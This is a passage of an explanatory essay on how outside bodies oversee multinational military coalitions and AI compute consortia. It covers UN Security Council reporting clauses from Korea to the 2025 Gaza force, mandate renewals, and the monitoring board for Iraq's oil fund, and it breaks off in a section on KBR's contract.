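# External oversight of multinational military and compute consortia

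## What it means to oversee a consortium without controlling it

A consortium is a standing arrangement in which several states pool forces, intelligence, facilities or computing power for joint use. A multinational force combines troops from two or more states for a common task, while a compute consortium combines compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Usually one member, the dominant member, supplies so much of the total that it also holds most of the information. Outside bodies such as parliaments, auditors and inspectorates, and the UN Security Council when it authorises a military coalition, have a claim to know what the consortium does although they do not direct it. External oversight concerns what these bodies can find out and what, if anything, happens as a result.

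US military doctrine, set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Multinational Operations* (2019), distinguishes alliances, which rest on a formal agreement for broad, long-term objectives, from coalitions, which are typically ad hoc and deal with a single problem. Ad hoc forces can still last for years. *Partners and Competitors* (Novosseloff and Sharland, 2019) counted more than forty forces that had worked alongside UN peace operations since the end of the Cold War with the Security Council's authorisation or recognition, and these lasted seven years on average. States send such forces partly for speed, since a UN panel found in 2015 that a UN contingent took about six months to deploy. These states also have their own interests in the country concerned, and some Western governments prefer to work outside the UN's chain of command because they distrust it.

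Compute consortia form mostly to share costs. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training a model to writing a book, and running it to printing copies. The cost of training is paid up front and does not depend on the number of users, so states could share it and then each run the finished model on their own machines. Existing examples are looser. The essay's main one, the Trillion Parameter Consortium, joins supercomputing centres and laboratories rather than governments.

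Pooling rarely produces equal partners. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) gives the classic explanation, treating joint defence as a public good, something that benefits every member whoever pays for it. Suppose a warship costs 10 units, and its protection is worth 12 to a large member and 3 to each of three small ones. The large member will buy it alone, and the small ones, already protected, have no reason to contribute. A second ship might be worth 8 to the large member and 2 to each of the others. Its total value of 14 exceeds its cost, but no single member gains enough to buy it, so the alliance goes without. As a result, the large member pays more than its proportional share, and the alliance as a whole spends too little. Zeckhauser later wrote that the central finding had held up across a wide range of circumstances, and cited Saudi Arabia's position in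 OPEC's production cuts as an example.

The state that pays most also tends to run the information system. In a lead-nation command, the structure used by the American-led force in Iraq, all members place their troops under one state's control. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that state provides the commander and most of the headquarters staff, is likely to dictate the language and procedures, and takes responsibility for planning, communications and the information structure. The other members fill some of the staff posts but rarely give up national command of their own soldiers. Each contingent therefore answers to two chains of command, and an outside body that follows only one will miss whatever passes through the other.

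*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* reports that American firms controlled nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute in October 2025, compared with 15 per cent for China and 5 per cent for Europe. Although those chips belong to companies rather than the US government, a consortium that included the United States would very probably have a dominant member, while one made up of mid-sized states might not.

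### Visibility, consultation and control

Visibility is what an outside body can learn about the consortium through reports, questions, inspections or presence. Control is the power to order, stop or change what the consortium does. Consultation lies between them, where the consortium must hear the outside body before deciding but does not have to follow its advice. For example, a parliamentary committee has visibility into a coalition's planned air campaign if it receives the list of target types. If the commander must wait for the committee's comments before approving the list, the committee is also consulted. It has control only if it can remove a type of target from the list.

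People often use "oversight" to mean both watching an organization and controlling it, perhaps because the best-known overseers can do both. In 1993 a joint committee of the US Congress defined congressional oversight as "review, monitoring, and supervision of the executive", and the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) still starts from that phrase. Review and monitoring are ways of seeing what an agency does. Supervision goes further, and Congress can back it by cutting the agency's funding or rewriting the law under which it works. Outside bodies overseeing a multinational consortium often have no such powers. The NATO Parliamentary Assembly, for example, brings together members of national parliaments to debate, but it has no budgetary or even consultative powers over NATO missions, as Born and Hänggi point out in *Governing the use of force under international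 auspices*.

### Five levels of visibility

The weakest form of oversight an outside body can have is to be told afterwards what the consortium has done. The consortium decides when to announce it and how to word it. The announcement puts on record an account that later evidence can contradict, but no rule requires the consortium to make one.

A reporting clause obliges the consortium to inform the outside body at set times or after set events. A missing report is then itself a breach, though the consortium still chooses what each report contains. NATO owed the Security Council a monthly report on its Stabilization Force in Bosnia, and the Gaza force that the Council authorised in November 2025 is subject to a six-monthly one. Regular reports also let readers compare one with the next. The duty to write them may push an organisation to examine itself, a benefit that the Congressional Research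 Service sees in the reports American agencies owe to Congress.

An overseer that can ask questions can choose the subject, including matters that a report left out. Keohane (2003), in *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force*, quotes with approval the view that the "initiative must be held by the questioners". But the overseer may not know what to ask, as Keohane concedes, and those questioned may refuse to answer. Congress faced the risk of refusal in its first investigation of the executive, which concerned the defeat of an American army by a coalition of Indian tribes in 1791. The House of Representatives asked for testimony and documents. President Washington cooperated, but only after he had concluded that a president ought to withhold papers whose disclosure would injure the public.

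An overseer that can inspect a consortium does not have to rely on the consortium's own account. It can send inspectors to a site, have auditors examine the books, or place a resident overseer inside the operation with a right to examine it. If the consortium declares a certain number of chips in a hall, an inspector can count them. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, describe a similar arrangement inside the World Bank, where a board of state representatives makes policy and a separate inspection panel checks that the organisation follows it. The weakness of inspection is its coverage, since a visitor sees only the rooms and days included in the visit.

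An inspector who may report only to the consortium can press only its managers, but permission to publish lets the inspector reach legislators, judges, voters and other governments, some of whom have powers the inspector lacks. For this reason Grant and Keohane want control over such information to extend beyond those who hold power and those who first authorised them.

The levels do not always build on one another. An inspector may see everything but be sworn to secrecy, while campaigners may publish freely about things they have never seen. Greenpeace did this in 1995, when it alleged that Shell's Brent Spar rig in the North Sea contained 5,000 tons of oil. After a media campaign that badly damaged Shell's reputation, Greenpeace had to admit that its estimate was far too high, and an independent certification body broadly confirmed Shell's own figures.

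### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), a paper on the US Congress, provides the standard terms for how an overseer uses its access. In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of agency activities on its own initiative, as in the yearly budget hearings, to detect violations of its goals and to discourage them by watching. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agency decisions, accuse agencies of violations and seek remedies, and it acts when one of them complains.

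The Congressional Research Service gives an example of the fire alarm from 2014. CNN, other media and the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs reported long waits for care at some veterans' hospitals and the deaths of patients on the waiting lists. Members of both parties in Congress then opened investigations and passed legislation.

McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress had rationally chosen to rely on complaints ("alarms") over routine inspections ("patrols"), contrary to the common charge that it neglected oversight. Patrols use up time on agencies that are behaving well, and legislators write their goals so vaguely that they often cannot recognise a violation until somebody complains.

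That reasoning may apply only partly to a consortium. An alarm depends on someone close to the harm who knows about it and knows where to complain. American veterans had votes, press attention and an inspector general. People living under a coalition's flight path may be unable to tell which member's aircraft dropped a bomb, and they do not vote in any of the member states. Grant and Keohane warn that even democracies act in a biased way towards non-citizens. At a data centre, a training run that exceeds an agreed limit may injure no one at the time, so only the staff would have anything to report. Patrols therefore probably matter more for consortia than they did for Congress, but they are of little use if the overseer cannot inspect what the consortium is doing.

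### Three hard cases

A member state's parliament counts as an outside body because it does not direct the consortium, but it may have real control over its own government's share. Some parliaments can approve a deployment beforehand and others cannot. Born and Hänggi add that even those with strong rights may lack the staff, the travel money or the will to contest a government's decision. A parliament's effect on the whole operation also depends on how much its state contributes. The operation goes on if a small member's parliament brings its contingent home, but it may well end if the dominant member's legislature cuts off the money, so the same legal power can give that legislature something close to control of the whole.

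A junior member of a consortium can know very little about its operations. In the late 1990s almost two-thirds of the military personnel under UN command came from countries that did not sit on the Security Council. Keohane, drawing on work by Charlotte Ku and Harold Jacobson, notes that these countries had no say in the initial mandate and were not present if the Council changed it mid-operation. The problem also arises within coalitions, as when Dutch aircraft bombed Hawija in Iraq in 2015 on intelligence that came largely from the United States. A junior member is not an outside body, because it takes part in the operation, but a good outside inspector may see more of the operation than a small ally does.

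The definitions are hardest to apply to an overseer that may block one action but cannot direct the operation, such as an auditor with the right to withhold a payment. Control includes the power to stop an action, so the auditor has some control. Grant and Keohane would class that power under checks and balances, which prevent an act by requiring a second institution's agreement. They reserve the word "accountability" for exposure, judgement and sanction after the act. In the American constitution, the president's veto is a check and impeachment is a form of accountability. The auditor seems best described as controlling one step and overseeing the rest. The power to withhold a payment also helps the auditor learn about the operation, since the consortium has to explain the payment to get it released.

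### How information can constrain without command

Information constrains a consortium only if somebody can use it to impose a penalty. Grant and Keohane list seven ways of doing so, from dismissal by a superior to the loss of investors. Those most relevant to a consortium work through reputation, funding, the renewal of a mandate and legal action. All of them operate after the event, though officials who expect exposure may behave differently beforehand.

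Reputation can hold people accountable almost without other sanctions. US Supreme Court justices serve for life and Congress cannot reduce their salaries, but they must give written reasons, and Keohane thinks a devastating critique of an opinion is a real penalty for its author. States are harder to restrain this way. In 2003 France, Germany and Russia tried to restrain the United States by denying legitimacy to its attack on Iraq. Grant and Keohane judged that the United States was largely immune to this pressure because it had so much military force of its own and its public did not mind foreign criticism.

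Funders can demand reports and stop paying if they dislike them. The Soviet Union refused to pay for the UN's operation in the Congo in the early 1960s, and the United States began a long struggle over its own UN dues in the mid-1980s. But in both cases a powerful state was pressuring an international organisation. Outside funders have little leverage over a dominant member, because a state that funds itself depends only on its own legislature for money.

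A consortium whose mandate has an end date must ask the outside body for more time, and the body's questions carry weight when it does. But renewal can become a formality. According to Novosseloff and Sharland, the Security Council renewed the mandate of France's Operation Licorne in Côte d'Ivoire in a single paragraph each time, up to 2016. In Kosovo, the mandate has no end date, and divisions within the Council prevented it from adopting a replacement.

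Courts decide only whether the people in charge obeyed the rules, and they can use an overseer's findings as evidence. But no strong international legal structure governs the conduct of the most powerful states. Grant and Keohane name the World Trade Organization as the major exception to those states' refusal to accept supervision.

This lends weight to an old objection that visibility without power changes nothing. Keohane's definition of accountability includes sanctions. In his example, Stalin was formally an agent of the Supreme Soviet, but a member who demanded an account from him would not have lived long. Grant and Keohane likewise hold that transparency is not enough without standards and sanctions, and that in world politics the powerful are the ones who can impose sanctions. Publicity can also do harm, and Grant and Keohane thought heavy criticism over large dams would make the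 World Bank reluctant to build more, including useful ones.

The usual reply is that the body that uncovers a problem need not be the one that punishes it. The journalists who reported on the veterans' hospitals had no authority over them, but Congress did, and it acted on what they found. Secrecy can also keep people who might have acted from knowing there was a problem. Keohane cites the months before the Rwandan genocide, when the Security Council quietly turned down a Belgian request to strengthen a UN mission. He argues that more open proceedings would improve the chance of exposing such inaction before it is too late. Critics and defenders can agree on this, but they disagree about whether a consortium with a dominant member leaves anyone who could act on the information. The most likely candidates are partners who could withdraw their contribution and the legislature that funds the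 dominant member, and either would have to learn of the problem while there was still time to change it.

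## Reports that a military coalition owes an outside body

The UN Security Council is better placed than most outside bodies to ask a coalition for information, because coalitions often come to it for legal authority to use force. The UN's founders expected the Council to have its own troops, and Article 43 of the UN Charter provides for agreements by which states would supply them, but states never concluded any. Vinuesa (2009), in *Present Problems of the Use of Force in International Law*, blames Cold War politics and abuse of the veto. The Council has instead delegated its power to use force to states with armies.

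The UN Security Council first determines, under Article 39 of the UN Charter, that a situation threatens or breaches the peace. It then authorises member states to use "all necessary means" or "all necessary measures", the customary phrases for military force, for a stated purpose. The resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. The participating states run the operation and usually pay for it. *Multinational Security Support mission in Haiti as latest Council authorization to States* (Sievers and Daws, 2023) quotes a warning from Boutros Boutros-Ghali, a former UN Secretary-General, that states may claim the Council's approval for measures it did not originally envisage. The Council is unlikely to notice this unless it hears what the force is doing.

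Article 54 of the UN Charter requires that the Security Council "at all times be kept fully informed" of what regional agencies do, or are considering doing, for peace and security. NATO, however, has always resisted being treated as such an agency. Yf Reykers, in the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The Hazards of the Peculiar UN-NATO Relationship*, attributes this mainly to NATO's reluctance to accept Article 54. The reporting duty of NATO and ad hoc coalitions therefore depends in practice on a sentence or two in the authorising resolution.

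### Seven reporting clauses

The oldest of these clauses dates from 7 July 1950, after North Korea had invaded the South. In *Resolution 84* (1950), adopted while the Soviet Union was absent, the UN Security Council recommended that states place their troops under an American command and asked the United States to provide "reports as appropriate on the course of action taken". In the French text, the reports are to be of appropriate importance and frequency, which left Washington to decide both. Later that month the Council also asked the command to report on civilian relief, and the French version of that request explicitly allowed it to do so whenever it judged this useful.

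Forty years later, in *Resolution 678* (1990), the Council authorised states cooperating with Kuwait to drive out the Iraqi army and asked "the States concerned" to keep it "regularly informed". The request sets no interval for reports and makes no particular state responsible for writing them, though it sounds firmer than the Korean wording.

The Council was far more exact about Bosnia, where a NATO-led force was to enforce the Dayton peace agreement. *Resolution 1031* (1995) called for reports at least monthly, with the first due within ten days. The Council also asked for separate reports from the High Representative, the official who oversaw the civilian side of the agreement. Its members could therefore compare the force's account with one from someone who did not command the troops.

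For Afghanistan, the Council went back to asking for "periodic reports" in a resolution printed in UN Press's *Security Council Authorizes International Security Force for Afghanistan* (2001). The reports came from the leadership of the International Security Assistance Force, which Britain led at first, and covered only that force's mandate. The United States was running a separate campaign, Operation Enduring Freedom. Britain told the Council that US Central Command would have authority over the assistance force so that the two operations did not conflict. The United States, the strongest military power in Afghanistan, thus had a say over the force that reported, but the reporting clause did not cover its own campaign.

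A 2003 UN Security Council resolution required the United States to report on behalf of the multinational force in Iraq "as appropriate and not less than every six months", according to the text in UN Press's *Security Council, Acting Unanimously, Calls for Power to Be Returned* (2003). An earlier draft set the same interval, so later negotiations did not shorten it. The Council adopted the resolution on 16 October 2003, and its *Resolution 1546* (2004) refers to an American report of 16 April 2004, exactly six months later.

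The Libya clause formally required the fastest reporting. The UN Security Council asked states using force to protect civilians there to inform the Secretary-General "immediately" of the measures they took. The Secretary-General had to report to the Council within seven days and every month thereafter. An official outside the coalition was therefore responsible for the regular reports, but he depended on its members for his facts. Reykers doubts that he had the staff or expertise to assess military information even if they had supplied all of it.

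In *Resolution 2803* (2025), the UN Security Council requests a written report every six months from the Board of Peace, which gives the Gaza force its strategic guidance.

| Operation | Who reports | How often | On what | When the authority ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, resolution 84 | The United States | "As appropriate" | The course of action taken | No date |
| Gulf War, resolution 678 | "The States concerned" | "Regularly" | Progress of their actions | No date |
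| Bosnia, resolution 1031 | States acting through NATO | At least monthly, the first within 10 days | Not specified | Review within a year, with a view to ending it |
| Afghanistan, resolution 1386 | The force's leadership, through the Secretary-General | "Periodic" | Progress on the mandate | After six months |
| Iraq, resolution 1511 | The United States, for the force | At least every six months | Efforts and progress | When the political process is complete, with a review within a year |
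| Libya, resolution 1973 | Participating states to the Secretary-General, who reports to the Council | States at once; Secretary-General within 7 days, then monthly | Measures taken and how the resolution is being carried out | No date in the paragraph on protecting civilians |
| Gaza, resolution 2803 | The Board of Peace | Every six months | "Progress related to the above" | 31 December 2027 |

The clauses became stricter about timing between 1950 and 1995, but the reporting interval for Gaza is six times as long as the one for Bosnia. The Council also became more willing to set an end date or a date for review.

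The Council has been much less demanding about content. In four of the seven clauses it asks for reports on "progress", which invites a list of achievements, and in the Bosnian one it specifies no subject. A report could leave out civilian deaths, detainees and the rules for opening fire and still satisfy the wording of most of the clauses. None of the clauses gives the Council a right to see the records behind a report. Iraq's oil money was a partial exception, since the Council wanted a separate audit board to monitor how it was spent.

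None of the clauses sets out consequences for a report that is late or lacking in detail. In all seven the Council "requests" a report, whereas in the Bosnia, Iraq and Gaza resolutions it "decides" when the authority will end or come up for review. The difference may matter, because UN members have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions. It is doubtful whether a late report would break a binding obligation, although everyone could see that it was late. The consequences depend on how the other members respond, and their best opportunity to act comes when the coalition needs their votes again.

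### Expiry dates and the veto

If a mandate has no end date, a Council member that wants to stop the coalition needs a new resolution, which a permanent member leading the coalition can veto. If the mandate has an end date, the leading state cannot use its veto to extend it and must win nine votes for renewal, with no veto from another permanent member.

Short mandates have been common since the 1990s. *Enforcement action by Member States authorized by the Security Council* (2023), a collection of texts from The Procedure of the UN Security Council, includes a three-month mandate for a force in Haiti in 2004 and an 18-month mandate for the NATO-led force that took over in Bosnia in 1996. The open-ended Kosovo mandate is an exception.

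Afghanistan is the clearest case of a reporting clause that became stricter at renewal. When the force's first six months ran out, the Council extended it for another six in *Resolution 1413* (2002) and replaced "periodic" reports with monthly ones. The renewal gave members an occasion to ask for the change, but the text does not explain it, so it may have reflected easy agreement rather than pressure.

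In Iraq the Security Council shared this leverage with the host government. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' guide to resolution 1546, the force needed a new resolution to stay past the scheduled end of its mandate in late 2005. UN Press reported that the same resolution would end the mandate early if Iraq asked. The Security Council kept that condition when it unanimously extended the mandate for another year, according to UN News's *UN Security Council extends mandate of multinational force in Iraq* (2005). An Iraqi government could therefore have ended the mandate without a Security Council vote, but was unlikely to do so if it relied on foreign troops for its safety.

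Council members rarely carry out the threat to let a force's authorisation expire, because a force that leaves suddenly may leave chaos behind. In *Resolution 2795* (2025), the Council voted unanimously to extend the EU-led force in Bosnia, a successor to the one authorised in 1995, for another 12 months. Members with doubts tend to abstain. Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Resolutions* records that China, Pakistan and Russia did so in September 2026, when the Council extended the Gang Suppression Force in Haiti for six months.

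Between renewals, a leading state that holds a veto, such as the United States, can block a resolution that demands monthly reports, sends investigators or ends the mandate early. The veto does not apply to procedural votes, so nine Security Council members can call a meeting over the leading state's objection. They can then question it in public but cannot compel it to answer.

### Brazil's proposal after Libya

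The Libyan operation of 2011 showed that the Council could do little with a reporting clause once a war had started. Five members abstained on the resolution, and UN Press's *Security Council Approves 'No-Fly Zone' over Libya* (2011) summarises their reasons. Russia said nobody had explained who would enforce the measures or what the limits of the engagement were. India thought the Council was acting with very little clear information. Brazil feared that force would end up "causing more harm than good" to the civilians it was supposed to protect.

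After NATO's campaign began, critics accused it of going beyond the protection of civilians. According to Reykers, they included Russia and Italy, itself a NATO member. Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, maintained in December 2011 that NATO had kept strictly within the resolution. Inquiries later examined some of the air strikes, but during the bombing the Council had no independent account to judge the dispute by.

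Brazil responded in November 2011 with a paper on what it called "responsibility while protecting". The name adapts "responsibility to protect", a principle that a UN summit endorsed in 2005. Under that principle, other states should act when a government fails to protect its people from mass atrocities. Brazil accepted that the Council might authorise force in such cases, but wanted states to exhaust peaceful means first and do as little harm as possible. It also wanted the Council to improve its procedures for monitoring how states interpreted and carried out its resolutions during an operation. Antonio Patriota, Brazil's ambassador to the UN, later asked specifically for briefings like those the Council receives on UN peacekeeping and for panels of experts to follow each operation.

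Western governments were mostly unenthusiastic about the idea. They objected that a fixed sequence from diplomacy to force could lead to more deaths when a massacre was imminent, and that close monitoring might restrict commanders too much. Brazil later relaxed its position on the sequence. The Council did not adopt the monitoring scheme.

The objection about sequence concerns the decision to go to war, so it does not apply to reports. The worry about commanders is more relevant. Reykers writes that military officials "shudder" at the thought of the Council taking decisions for them, and he quotes a NATO diplomat as saying that a shot, once fired, cannot be put back in the gun. But briefing the Council on strikes after they happen would not let it choose targets. A better reason for caution is that a panel might leak targeting intelligence, though that is a reason to limit what the panel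 could see and publish rather than to have no panel.

Reykers also considers reviving the Military Staff Committee, a largely dormant body made up of the permanent members' military chiefs. It could check that reports arrived and advise the Council on their contents. But three of its five members belong to NATO, so they would be examining their own work on a NATO operation. He concludes that Brazil's expert panel "might not be a bad idea after all", but concedes that any such mechanism needs agreement within a divided Council.

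### The Gaza force and its six-monthly report

In November 2025 the Council endorsed an American plan to end the war between Israel and Hamas, the armed group that had governed Gaza. Resolution 2803 makes the Board of Peace the territory's transitional administration and authorises an International Stabilization Force to help disarm Gaza's armed groups, protect civilians, secure the borders and train a Palestinian police force. Israel is to withdraw in stages from all but a security perimeter as the force takes control. The force has a "unified command acceptable to" the Board, and Arab News describes it as American-commanded. The United States also drafted the mandate, and President Trump chairs the Board, which reports on the force.

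Thirteen members voted in favour and none against, with China and Russia abstaining. The verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *10046th meeting* (2025) shows that several of those who voted yes were uneasy about how little they knew. Denmark would have liked more clarity on the role and composition of the Board and the force. Slovenia wanted the Council to receive clear terms of reference for the Board, and regular briefings in addition to the written reports. France said the Council should be ready to meet without waiting for the reports. These members voted for the text largely because they feared the ceasefire would collapse and because the Palestinian Authority and Arab governments supported it.

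China complained that members had repeatedly asked the United States for details and received no response. It also objected that the resolution contained no oversight "beyond the annual written reports", although the text requires reports every six months. Russia had sought "tools of accountability and control" for the Council, and said that members were now relying entirely on Washington's honour. Either country could have vetoed the resolution, but both explained that they had taken account of the Palestinian and Arab position. This suggests that it is hard to use a veto to get better reporting when the people affected want the force.

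Pakistan listed the reporting clause among the suggestions that the United States had accepted, and said that the reports must cover the force's mandate and activities. The adopted wording, "progress related to the above", is broad enough to include the mandate and activities but does not mention them. Under the peace plan annexed to the resolution, independent monitors are to verify that armed groups, including Hamas, give up their weapons, but the resolution provides no such monitors for the force.

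The Board dated its first report 15 May 2026, two days before the six months ended. Massoud reports in *Hamas refusal to disarm is still main obstacle* that the Board called Hamas's refusal to disarm the main barrier to reconstruction and urged the Council to "use all means at its disposal" to press the group. The Board also said that the ceasefire had largely held despite "near-daily" violations, and that the civilian deaths they caused could not be played down. It had secured $17 billion in pledges and wanted donors to release the money quickly.

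By the second report, in November 2026, the Board was criticising Israel at length as well. According to the Associated Press's *Board of Peace delivers bleak report on Gaza, warning of ceasefire collapse*, the Board blamed continued Israeli strikes and Hamas military activity for stalling the plan. It complained that Israel had still not let the Palestinian committee that was to run Gaza start work, which had delayed the force. Bloomberg adds that the Board called progress "limited" and "imperfect", and said that Israeli restrictions on supplies had hampered preparations for winter. The Board also noted that Israel justified the restrictions by the risk that Hamas would divert goods to military use.

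Nickolay Mladenov, the Board's senior official for Gaza, briefed the Council on 30 November. According to Arab News, he told members that Palestinian factions had agreed on 30 July to a plan to give up their weapons, but that the deal "still needs to be tested in reality". He urged Israel to halt strikes that were not a response to an immediate threat, and Hamas to end all militant activity. He also said that the Board had called in only about $280 million of the $17 billion pledged, because it collected money only as needed.

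The force had still not deployed. Israel had signed an agreement allowing deployment only the day before the briefing, and Mladenov said this opened the way for the first troops. Morocco, Kosovo and Albania had signed agreements to take part, and the force's logistics base was ready. By then the Council's authorisation for the force was almost half over.

If the Board keeps to its timetable, it will deliver two more reports before the mandate ends on 31 December 2027, the second about six weeks before that date. Until the mandate ends, the United States can veto any attempt to tighten the clause. To extend the mandate, it will need China and Russia to vote in favour or abstain. The United States could try to continue without a mandate, but its ambassador told the Council that the resolution gave troop-contributing countries "the framework they need", and some of them might leave if it lapsed.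 Council members that want better information will therefore have the most bargaining power in late 2027. Their options will still be limited, because the resolution says that any renewal for the force must be in full cooperation with Egypt and Israel.

### What a body can reveal about itself

In its November report, the Board criticised Israel before the Council on matters that Israel would rather have kept quiet, and admitted that its own central project was behind schedule. Statements that go against an author's interest are usually the most believable parts of a self-report. The report therefore counts against the suspicion about the Gaza clause that a Board chaired by the American president would protect Israel, a close American ally.

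However, the Board aimed most of this criticism at others. In the press accounts it appears to be held back by Israel, Hamas and a shortage of funds, and in both reports it asks the Council for support. An organisation whose plan has stalled has good reason to describe the obstacles it faces, and its description may be accurate. It has less reason to ask whether it planned badly or chose the wrong partners, and an outside reader can seldom tell whether it considered these questions.

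Readers can check some of what the Board says against other sources. Bloomberg presented the Board's report alongside a UN human rights office count, based on figures from Gaza's health ministry, of more than 1,600 Palestinians killed by Israeli strikes since the ceasefire. Journalists and UN agencies can also see whether aid trucks arrive and whether soldiers have deployed. They are much less likely to see a force's orders, intelligence or internal findings after a shooting, so a false or incomplete report about these could go uncorrected for years.

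The Board has not yet had to report on the conduct of its own troops, because it has had none in Gaza. Its frankness about Israel and Hamas is therefore weak evidence of how it would report a killing by its own soldiers.

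## Standing committees and audit boards

The Board of Peace writes its own reports on Gaza, and the Security Council has nobody of its own to check them. A standing committee can do this kind of checking. It meets regularly while the consortium operates, so it can ask again if it gets a poor answer. How much it learns depends largely on its terms of reference, the document that sets its membership, powers and procedures.

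### What the founders have to decide

The members of a standing committee or audit board can be officials from the consortium's member states, who understand the operation but share responsibility for it, or outsiders, who are freer to criticise but have to learn how the operation works from the people they oversee. Overseers from several countries can also sit together, as they do in the council of Five Eyes intelligence oversight bodies. A seat on any of these committees does not carry a share of control over the consortium, as a vote inside it would, such as the weighted votes proposed for some shared AI projects.

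Whoever drafts a committee's terms of reference can narrow its work before it starts. If the consortium has to agree to the terms, it can delay oversight by disputing them, and it usually keeps operating in the meantime.

A committee benefits more from a right to demand documents than from a right to receive them. But the right to demand them may cover only the consortium's own files, even when a member government holds the important ones.

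Most committees leave the detailed checking of accounts to an accounting firm. Whoever signs the firm's contract can delay signing it, and the firm may hope for more work from whoever pays it. Committee members also tend to have other jobs, so without their own staff they may have nobody to follow up on overdue replies.

The founders decide whether the committee may publish and when it closes. Auditors finish their work months after the spending they examine, so a committee that closes on the same day as the operation will never read the last audit.

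### A board to watch Iraq's oil money

After the 2003 invasion, the United States and its partners governed Iraq through the Coalition Provisional Authority. UN Security Council resolution 1483 of 22 May 2003 gave the authority control of the Development Fund for Iraq and required it to spend the fund transparently and for the benefit of Iraqis. The fund held the country's oil revenue, Iraqi assets frozen abroad and money left over from the UN's Oil-for-Food programme. In 2005, Henry Waxman, the senior Democrat on the US House Committee on Government Reform, put the fund's income during the occupation at $20.6 billion.

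The resolution also provided for an International Advisory and Monitoring Board. Its members represented the heads of the UN, the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and the Arab Fund for Economic and Social Development, a regional lender. None of these institutions belonged to the coalition, so the board was entirely external to it.

It took five months to agree on what the board could do. *Racing the Deadline* (2004), by the Open Society Institute, a foundation that campaigned for openness about oil revenue, attributes the delay to a first draft written in Washington. That draft would have limited the board to confirming that other people's audits met international standards, and the four institutions insisted on wider powers of inspection. While the two sides argued, the occupation authority spent about $3.9 billion of Iraqi oil revenue without any independent audit.

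The United States gave way in October 2003, just before a conference in Madrid where it hoped other governments would help pay for Iraq's reconstruction. The heads of the four institutions approved the terms on 21 October. The International Advisory and Monitoring Board printed them in full in its report on the occupation period.

| Choice | What the terms provided |
|---|---|
| Members | One from each of the four institutions, plus up to five observers without a vote |
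| Documents | A right to review all records, and to meet all staff, relevant to the board's mandate |
| Auditors | The occupation authority nominated and appointed them, and the board had to approve them |
| Special audits | The board could order them and set their scope after consulting the authority |
| Money | The four institutions paid for the board, and the Iraqi fund paid for the auditors |
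| Staff | A secretariat in Baghdad |
| Publication | All audit reports, and the board's minutes and reports within 30 days of completion |
| End | Soon after a recognised, representative Iraqi government took office |

The board had strong powers on paper, and its terms overrode any conflicting decree by the occupation authority. But the terms set no penalty for failing to cooperate. The Open Society Institute pointed out that the board could neither compel the authority to help with an investigation nor punish it for mismanagement.

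The board first met on 5 December 2003, more than six months after the Council provided for it. According to the IMF's *Organizational Meeting of the International Advisory and Monitoring Board for Iraq* (2003), the four institutions split the costs equally in keeping with the board's independence. Violence in Baghdad kept the board from opening its secretariat there, so the members and their advisers divided the work among themselves.

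The board did not approve an auditor, the accounting firm KPMG, until 24 March 2004, three months before the occupation authority was due to hand power to an Iraqi government. It had earlier rejected one of the authority's candidates after obtaining information that the authority's selection committee had lacked.

Iraqis, whose money it was, had no vote on the board. An Iraqi observer asked for one at the March meeting, but the members refused because they were reluctant to amend the terms. The Open Society Institute warned that a future Iraqi government might reject findings that Iraqis had taken so little part in. In June 2004, Security Council resolution 1546 gave Iraq a full member and kept the board in existence after the handover.

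### Oil without meters

In February 2004 the occupation authority told the board that nobody was metering Iraq's crude oil production. Accountants could confirm that the money from recorded sales had reached the fund, but they could not compare the amount of oil produced with the amount sold. They therefore could not have detected from the accounts whether oil was diverted before it was recorded.

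The board recommended meters in March. In June the authority replied that it had set money aside but that security and technical problems had delayed the contract. Open Society Institute's *Audit Finds More Irregularities and Mismanagement of Iraq’s Revenues* (2004) records that there were still no meters when the occupation ended later that month. The authority believed that smugglers had taken oil out of the country but could not estimate how much. KPMG therefore qualified its audit opinion, accepting the accounts only with a stated reservation.

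The board also found that the authority was trading crude and fuel oil to neighbouring countries for electricity and other goods. No cash changed hands, so the trades did not appear in the fund's accounts. The board calculated that the trades should have produced $16.5 million for a UN compensation fund, which was entitled to 5 per cent of Iraq's oil revenue. At that rate the trades had a recorded value of about $330 million. It was difficult to determine whether Iraq had received a fair price for the oil.

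KPMG also had trouble auditing the spending. Open Society Institute's *Disorder, Negligence and Mismanagement* (2004) quotes an interim report in which the firm complained of "resistance from CPA staff" to its requests for information. The staff had told KPMG that they were already overworked and that its audit was a low priority. The board's report describes the same staff as fully cooperative despite their rapid turnover. The staff may have attended the board's meetings willingly but neglected the accountants' requests, or the board may have been diplomatic because it still needed their help.

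When auditing the accounts for the first half of 2004, KPMG could not locate 37 contract files covering $185 million. The Kurdish regional government refused to open its books. It had received $1.4 billion from the fund six days before the handover, according to extracts from the audit in the House Committee on Government Reform's *International Auditors Find Serious Problems with Bush Administration’s Management of Iraqi Funds* (2004). The Kurdish government said it had not spent the money, but KPMG received no documents to confirm this.

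None of this proves large-scale theft. Stuart Bowen, the American inspector general for Iraq's reconstruction, criticised the controls over $8.8 billion that the authority had passed to Iraqi ministries. But he told Congress that his audit had not found that the money was lost, stolen or fraudulently paid out by US officials. Because the records are poor, both accusers and defenders lack evidence, a serious problem for a fund whose managers had promised transparency.

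### The blacked-out audits

The largest dispute concerned Kellogg Brown and Root (KBR), a subsidiary of Halliburton, the company Vice President Dick Cheney had once run. In March 2003 the US Army Corps of Engineers gave KBR a no-bid contract to restore Iraq's oil industry. The contract was cost-plus, meaning the government would repay KBR's costs and add a fee. KBR's work grew to include importing fuel for Iraqi consumers.

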